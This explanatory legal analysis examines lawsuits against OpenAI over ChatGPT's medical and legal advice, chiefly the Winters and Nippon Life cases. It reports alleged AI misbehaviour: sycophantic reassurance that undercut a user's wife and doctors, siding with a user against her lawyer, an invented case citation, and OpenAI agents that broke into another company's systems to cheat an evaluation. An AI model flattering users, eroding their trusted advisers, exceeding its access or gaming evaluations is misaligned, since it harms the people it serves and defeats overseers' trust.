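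ChatGPT resembles both in some ways. It supplies information as a book does, but it also uses a person's blood pressure readings to tell them what to do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against a chatbot company to the extent that they concerned its app's design rather than the ideas expressed in the app. The defendant companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

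On that reasoning, Winters can attack the memory and the flattery as product defects more easily than the diagnosis of dysautonomia. This is awkward for him, because he says the diagnosis and the advice to rest kept him in the recliner. His negligence claims don't depend on calling ChatGPT a product, but the plaintiffs in the mushroom case lost on negligence too.

### Free speech and Section 230

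OpenAI could argue that the Constitution protects ChatGPT's answers, or at least the public's right to receive them. If every wrong answer about health could lead to a large verdict, a developer might block the subject entirely, and people who can't get a doctor's appointment would lose the most. The judge in *Garcia* declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, which left the question open, and a California court is free to disagree. Even if the answers are speech, OpenAI could still be liable for them, since doctors pay damages for careless advice that is only words.

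Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Because of this law, a person harmed by medical advice in a Facebook post usually can't sue Facebook. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o learned from other people's writing and rearranges it in response to a user's request, much as a search engine selects an excerpt from a web page. Courts have held that Section 230 protects such excerpts.

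Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A search engine copies text that people wrote, but ChatGPT generated the sentence telling Winters that his groin pain was harmless. Section 230 is therefore probably one of OpenAI's weaker defenses. Even if it covered the text, a court might let the design claims proceed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block a claim that a feature of Snapchat encouraged dangerous driving.

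### Disclaimers, terms of use and the user's own choices

*Walters* is OpenAI's best precedent on disclaimers. The judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's statements about the radio host as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. The journalist who received the statements doubted them and soon established that they were false, but Winters says he believed what he read and acted on it. A jury might also give little weight to a general statement that ChatGPT makes mistakes when the answer above it said that a particular pain was not dangerous.

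In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI went further than the label. It told users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, generally limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount a user had paid in the past year, and sent most disputes to private arbitration unless the user had opted out. Arbitration could help OpenAI by keeping the case away from a jury. The liability cap is less secure, because California's highest court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a seller's contract terms did not limit its strict liability to an injured buyer. Wan's parents can also argue that they never agreed to the terms themselves.

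OpenAI may argue that Winters made his own decisions. His wife is a registered nurse, and emergency workers had seen him in June. Under California law, a victim's own carelessness reduces the award but doesn't cancel it. If a jury put his losses at $5 million and found him 40% at fault, he would receive $3 million.

Winters answers that ChatGPT weakened the influence of the people who could have helped him. When he wrote that he had not managed to explain his condition to his wife, ChatGPT called explaining it "an impossible ask." The day after the embolism, it described her insistence on a rehabilitation program as "pressure." That message can't have caused the embolism, but it supports his account of how ChatGPT had been treating other people's advice.

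### What would have happened without the advice

Winters must show that ChatGPT's advice was a substantial factor in his injury. The advice need not be the only cause, but he loses if the same injury would have happened without it.

His doctors' statements support two accounts of the clots. In the first, ChatGPT told him to stay in the recliner, and weeks of sitting caused them. OpenAI can reply that he was too dizzy to walk and would have sat there anyway. In the second, he already had clots when he became dizzy at home. His doctors thought smaller embolisms might have caused that dizziness, which would mean that ChatGPT missed the real illness and delayed its treatment.

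The two accounts partly conflict. If a small clot caused the dizzy spell on June 4, resting in the recliner can't have caused it, because he had not yet begun the rest plan. Both accounts could still be partly true if sitting still made an existing problem worse. Medical experts would have to say which is more likely.

The missed-diagnosis account requires three things: that he would have seen a doctor, that the doctor would have found the clots in time, and that treatment would have prevented the crisis. Suppose the chances are 80%, 80% and 90%, each assuming that the step before it happened:

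$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.58$$

That is above 50%, which is enough in a civil case. If the chance that he would have seen a doctor were only 60%, the combined probability would fall to about 43%, and he should lose. California courts have refused to award damages for losing a less-than-even chance of a better outcome. These numbers are invented, and jurors don't multiply probabilities like this, but the example shows why OpenAI needs to cast serious doubt on only one step.

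The visit by emergency workers on June 8 helps OpenAI on the second step, because professionals saw him and did not send him to a hospital, but they could not have scanned his lungs. By July 13 he had a sore groin and had been sitting for five weeks, so a doctor would have had much more reason to look for a clot. A correct diagnosis would have been more likely at a later visit, but treatment would have had less time to work.

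Wan's parents must show that stopping the drug caused her death, because about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly each year, including some who take their medication. A study of American Medicaid patients by Faught and colleagues (2008) found that deaths were roughly three times as common in periods when patients did not take their epilepsy drugs as prescribed. If stopping lamotrigine tripled Wan's risk, about two of every three deaths among patients in her position would not have happened on the drug, which is more than the law requires. This argument holds only if a seizure or another effect of her epilepsy killed her, and her own risk may have differed from the average. Her parents must also prove that without ChatGPT's schedule she would have stayed on the drug or tapered more safely.

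### What the chat logs can prove

Winters's lawyers can quote his conversation with ChatGPT, whereas the doctors in the bromide poisoning case never saw their patient's conversation and could only guess what ChatGPT had said. A patient who sues a doctor often has to rely on memory and the doctor's notes, but here both sides can read the exact words and see when Winters received them. The timing matters because a reassurance given hours before the embolism is better evidence of causation than one given in March.

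Chat logs can also hurt the plaintiff's case. OpenAI can quote the early advice to see a healthcare provider, a later mention of a neurologist, and a remark that certain drugs could help "with a skilled provider." It can also point out that Winters was already staying away from the hospital when he wrote about his church. ChatGPT praised that decision, but the message alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it. Winters says he repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was sure he didn't need medical care. Those questions may help him more than any of the answers, because they suggest he was still open to going to the hospital.

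No one can tell from a log what he would have done if he had received a different answer. Asking GPT-4o the same questions again would not settle this either, because its replies drew on memories of earlier chats and can vary between attempts. The complete record therefore matters more than a few screenshots, but the families of people who have died may not have it. In a suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut, the victim's estate said OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history, Fortune (2025) reported. A court can order a company to produce such records if they still exist.

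### Benchmarks and failure studies as evidence

Damages depend on how GPT-4o behaved and what OpenAI knew by July 2025. OpenAI's own HealthBench paper may be the most useful document for Winters here. Published in May 2025, two months before the embolism, it reported a score of 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, a reasoning model. He can argue that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was much worse at health questions and already had a safer alternative.

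OpenAI could reply that o3 was slower and more expensive to run, and that Winters could have chosen it after he bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription that June. It could also argue that a low HealthBench score often reflects missing details rather than dangerous advice. These points are fair, but few users would know that one of the available models was better for medical questions.

Winters relies on the Mount Sinai study, in which ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies. The study appeared seven months after his embolism, so it can't show what OpenAI knew beforehand. It also tested a different model, GPT-5 mini, although Winters's lawyers say ChatGPT Health was built on GPT-4o's "foundational architecture." They also complain that a newer model stayed below a "70% success rate" on realistic conversations. That figure is probably a HealthBench score, not the percentage of answers that were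 correct.

The study is more relevant to Winters's demand that OpenAI halt ChatGPT Health, since that depends on how safe the product is now. The later results that favor OpenAI are also more relevant to that demand, including the panel of physicians that preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to those of other doctors. Winters describes months of conversation with a chatbot that remembered his illnesses and his faith, which neither kind of test covers. In an August 2025 post about users in distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

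Improvements since 2025 could also count against OpenAI. California courts don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's highest court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. Winters could use a later model's better handling of emergencies to argue that a safer design was possible. OpenAI would argue that nobody knew how to build that model in June 2025.

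## Nippon Life v. OpenAI and liability for legal advice

Nippon Life v. OpenAI is the best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT's legal advice. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, because a woman who was suing the insurer had used ChatGPT for her case. Nippon never asked ChatGPT for legal advice itself, but it wants OpenAI to pay what it spent responding to her.

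### The settlement and the motion to reopen it

The settlement and the court's rulings are on the public record, but Nippon Life's account of what ChatGPT told Graciela Dela Torre is an allegation. Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose employees had disability insurance from Nippon Life. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), the insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped her benefits in 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled. She sued, then settled on January 2, 2024, accepting a payment and giving up all claims related to the policy. The court then dismissed the case "with prejudice," so she could not bring it again.

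A year later, she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied on January 7, 2025, that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted" (manipulated into doubting her own judgment), and that ChatGPT's answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and began representing herself.

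ChatGPT allegedly drafted her motion to reopen the case. One of its arguments was that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. That argument was weak because it relied on a federal rule about misconduct by "an opposing party," which doesn't cover a person's own lawyers. The judge denied the motion on February 13, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit."

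Dela Torre had just filed a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Kalish puts Dela Torre's filings in the two cases at more than 60. The tallies of her filings in Nippon's complaint add up to nearly 90, even without a duplicate. The filings include a subpoena in the closed case, with five days to respond, and a demand that Nippon's lawyer prove he had been injured in an accident, which she filed after the judge had granted him extra time.

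One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina, but no such decision exists. When Nippon asked about the case, ChatGPT gave the same false citation and a summary. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case called *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011 that concerned an arbitration clause, as the invented one supposedly did. ChatGPT may therefore have attached an invented citation to the name of a real case.

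Nippon's evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings is mostly circumstantial. Nippon points to the filings' phrasing and layout, including a "scales of justice" icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. Winters could quote his own chats, but Nippon has to get Dela Torre's from her or from OpenAI. Several courts have protected self-represented litigants' chats as work product.

### Why the opponent is suing

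Even if ChatGPT were a licensed lawyer, Nippon could not normally sue it for malpractice. In *Pelham v. Griesheimer* (1982), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a lawyer generally owes a duty of care only to the client, unless the client hired the lawyer mainly to benefit someone else. A duty of care to the opposing party would make it hard for a lawyer to represent the client.

Nippon therefore can't rely on carelessness alone, and two of its three claims depend on what OpenAI knew or intended. Unlike a user, Nippon never accepted OpenAI's terms of use, so the disclaimers, damages cap and arbitration clause don't bind it.

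The usual remedy for frivolous filings is to ask the judge to sanction the person who filed them. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI told the court that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT, and that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. But sanctions are of limited use to Nippon if she can't pay them, and she has repeatedly said in court that she is poor.

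Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing. Some of that money presumably went on other work, and Nippon has an incentive to claim a high figure, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how much a person using a chatbot can cost an opponent who has to pay lawyers to respond.

Nippon also wants $10 million in punitive damages, 33 times its claimed loss. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional. Nippon also asks the court to bar OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. If the court counted answering ordinary legal questions as practicing law, that order would affect tenants and debtors in the state who ask ChatGPT about the law.

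### Interference with the settlement

To win on its first claim, Nippon must prove that it had a valid contract, that OpenAI knew of it, that OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, that she broke it as a result, and that the breach caused a loss.

The judge has held the settlement valid, but the other elements are harder to prove. OpenAI could argue that she didn't break the contract. A release gives the other side a defense if the person sues again, but the new lawsuit is a breach only if the person also promised not to sue. Nippon describes a release and an agreement to dismiss the case, and she did dismiss it, but Nippon describes no separate promise not to sue.

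Inducement is also doubtful because Dela Torre wanted to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT. She wrote to her lawyer on January 3, and Nippon dates her use of ChatGPT for legal help to about January 7. Nippon's best answer is the "gaslighted" exchange, in which ChatGPT allegedly persuaded her not to trust her lawyer, who had correctly told her to stop. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Nippon cites, persuasion alone can be inducement. But it also protects a person who gives honest advice on request, so a friend who sincerely told Dela Torre to fight on would probably not be liable for interference.

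Nippon relies on *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), in which Blizzard brought an interference claim against MDY for selling a program that automatically played Blizzard's game *World of Warcraft*. MDY knew that customers who used the program were breaking their contracts with Blizzard. OpenAI sells a general-purpose program, and it had no comparable reason to know about Dela Torre's settlement.

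### Helping to abuse the legal process

Abuse of process means using a legal procedure for a purpose it was not designed for. Nippon must show that Dela Torre had an ulterior motive and misused a procedure. It says she acted out of revenge, and cites the subpoena and the demand for medical proof as examples of misuse.

Anger doesn't prove an ulterior motive, since many people who sue are angry but still want to win. Illinois courts interpret this tort narrowly, and filing a weak motion is usually not enough to prove it. The subpoena is better evidence because she had no right to demand documents in a closed case.

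Nippon must then connect OpenAI to the abuse. The four decisions it cites for holding helpers liable come from courts outside Illinois. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a terrorism case, the Supreme Court held that providing a service to the general public does not ordinarily make a company responsible for a user's wrongdoing. Nippon can reply that ChatGPT did more than carry Dela Torre's messages, because it allegedly wrote the filings.

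Causation is easier to show for this claim than for interference. Without ChatGPT, Dela Torre might still have tried to reopen her case, but with injured hands and no legal training, she probably would not have produced nearly 90 filings.

### Whose intent?

OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit in May 2026. It called ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice and argued that a program that predicts words "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent." OpenAI's position, as summarized in Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), is that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT.

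Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal work while calling ChatGPT a mere predictor of words. The two positions are compatible, since something can be useful without intending anything, as a book of legal forms is. OpenAI's statement in its motion that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" is harder to defend, given that the company announced six months later that Astra for Law "leads in legal intelligence."

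Nippon replied that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, shown by how it trained the model, and that a maker is responsible for its tool. It also argued that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. This argument is weak unless a person at OpenAI read the chats. Email providers also scan messages for abuse, but few people would say they therefore know about every contract their users mention.

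The argument about makers and tools comes from product liability, which often doesn't require intent. But Nippon has not brought a product liability claim, and that rule doesn't apply to the claims it did bring, so it still has to show that OpenAI intended to interfere with the settlement.

Nippon turned to legal scholarship for help with this. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that intent in law has never simply meant what goes on in someone's mind. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' intent to them. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. On this view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the company behind it responsible, without deciding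 whether the system has a mind.

Gervais and Nay also ran an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a small server program with a login. Over 50 trials, they introduced obstacles such as missing components and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it almost always tried a new approach instead of repeating a failed command. Courts treat such persistence in people as evidence of purpose.

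OpenAI objects that persistence isn't enough and that the AI must have "desired" the outcome. That test is too narrow, because tort law also counts a result as intended if the person knew it was substantially certain to follow. The experiment gives Nippon limited support because the agent pursued a goal that Gervais and Nay had given it. By analogy, ChatGPT was pursuing Dela Torre's goal of reopening her case, which is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

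Nippon gets more help from the five factors that Gervais and Nay propose for treating an AI system's behavior as intentional: how independently it acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and where the company deploys it. Nippon alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, which would explain why it sided with Dela Torre against her lawyer. Even if that is true, a general aim of keeping people chatting is different from intending Dela Torre to break a particular contract. Gervais and Nay say that intent sufficient for one legal purpose may not be sufficient for another.

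Nippon later pointed the court to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and said they acted on what they knew in order to cheat an evaluation. Nippon argues that this account contradicts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a word predictor.

The comparison does undermine OpenAI's broadest claim, that the technology cannot have knowledge or intent. But engineers often describe software as "knowing" or "trying" without meaning it in the legal sense. The agents were also newer than the version of ChatGPT that Dela Torre used in early 2025, and they broke into computers without permission, while ChatGPT did what she asked.

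The case was still pending on October 9, and public reports up to early December show no ruling on OpenAI's motion. At this stage the judge must assume that the facts Nippon alleges are true and decide whether they would justify a claim. If the judge allows any claim to proceed, Nippon will still have to prove those facts.

### The statute Nippon chose

The unauthorized-practice claim doesn't require proof that OpenAI knew about the settlement. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* calls it the most novel of the three claims. Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly, to include preparing court papers and giving legal advice to clients. ChatGPT allegedly did both for Dela Torre.

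Illinois has two statutes restricting who may practice law. The nineteenth-century Attorney Act provides that "no person" may practice law without a license. The 1917 Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls the 1917 act the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon relied only on the Attorney Act.

That choice lets OpenAI argue that ChatGPT is not a person. That argument would be irrelevant under the 1917 act, because OpenAI is a corporation. The court would only have to decide whether supplying a chatbot that drafts motions counts as providing legal services.

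Suing under the Attorney Act does not necessarily defeat Nippon's claim. Nippon is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and "person" in Illinois statutes generally includes corporations. The Supreme Court also held in *Johnson v. City of Shelby* (2014) that federal courts should not dismiss a complaint merely because it states the legal theory imperfectly. Nippon could ask to add a claim under the 1917 act. If it doesn't, and loses because the Attorney Act covers only people, the ruling would leave open whether the 1917 act applies to chatbots.

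A bigger obstacle is that the Attorney Act may not protect Nippon. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the licensing requirement protects the litigant from the mistakes of unqualified "pretenders," and the litigant who received the advice here was Dela Torre. An opponent usually benefits when the other side gets bad legal advice. Nippon did win the motion, and its complaint is about the cost of winning it.

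### If the user sued instead

A user who lost a case because of ChatGPT's advice could sue for negligence or a defective product, as Winters did, without proving that OpenAI intended anything. Such claims are difficult because bad legal advice usually costs people money rather than injuring them.

Courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. In *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let the owner of a cracked grain tank recover repair costs and lost profits through product liability. If the tank had collapsed on a worker, the worker could have claimed for the injury and for lost wages. Winters can seek compensation for his lost career because it followed from a physical injury, the blood clots in his lungs. A shopkeeper who lost the same income because ChatGPT misread her lease probably couldn't recover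 it through product liability. The rule often blocks negligence claims too.

In *Collins v. Reynard* (1992), the Illinois Supreme Court let clients sue their lawyers for negligence over purely financial losses, an exception to the general rule against such claims. Nippon's case could affect whether ChatGPT users can use this exception against OpenAI. If a court decides that OpenAI practices law, users can argue that it owes them the duties of a lawyer, but that argument becomes much harder if OpenAI persuades the court that ChatGPT is only a tool.

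It is also doubtful that legal advice counts as a product. Gervais and Nay discuss a federal appeals court decision that a risk-assessment tool used by judges was information, not a product. They distinguish that tool from chatbots sold to the public and designed to encourage emotional dependence. A wrong filing deadline looks more like information than a design feature, although a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user might count as a design feature.

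Illinois also allows some suits over careless false information, but mainly against businesses that supply information to guide others in their business transactions. That might help the shopkeeper, but not a father who asks about custody. Consumer protection laws can cover lost money, but the user would have to point to a misleading statement by OpenAI about its product, and a wrong answer alone may not be enough. The liability cap in OpenAI's terms is also a bigger obstacle to claims for lost money than to claims for injuries, because courts are more willing to enforce such caps when only money was lost.

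### What a lost case is worth

Suppose a worker has a $50,000 claim against an employer, and ChatGPT gives her a deadline that is a month too late. To recover what she lost, she would probably have to prove that she would have won the original case, as a client must when suing a lawyer for malpractice. Lawyers call this the "case within a case." She would get the full $50,000 if the jury thought she would more likely than not have won, and nothing otherwise.

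| Chance that she would have won | Average value of the claim before costs | Award under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| 40% | $20,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $0 |

This rule disadvantages people whose claims are too weak to interest a lawyer, and these people may depend on ChatGPT most. A claim with less than an even chance of winning may still be worth something in a settlement. Many courts also limit the award to what the employer could have paid.

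The loss is easier to value when bad advice leads someone to reject a settlement, because the jury doesn't need to guess how a trial would have gone. If a worker turned down $4,000 because ChatGPT overstated her chances, and the court then ruled against her, her loss is $4,000. She still has to prove that she would have accepted the offer with better advice.

As in the medical cases, the user must also show that the advice caused the harm. For example, if a tenant would have ignored the eviction papers anyway, a wrong deadline from ChatGPT caused her no harm.

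Dela Torre herself would struggle to show a loss. The release left her with almost no chance of winning more from Nippon, and her lawyer had told her so before ChatGPT's alleged advice not to trust him. She could cite her time, court costs and any sanctions she had to pay as losses.
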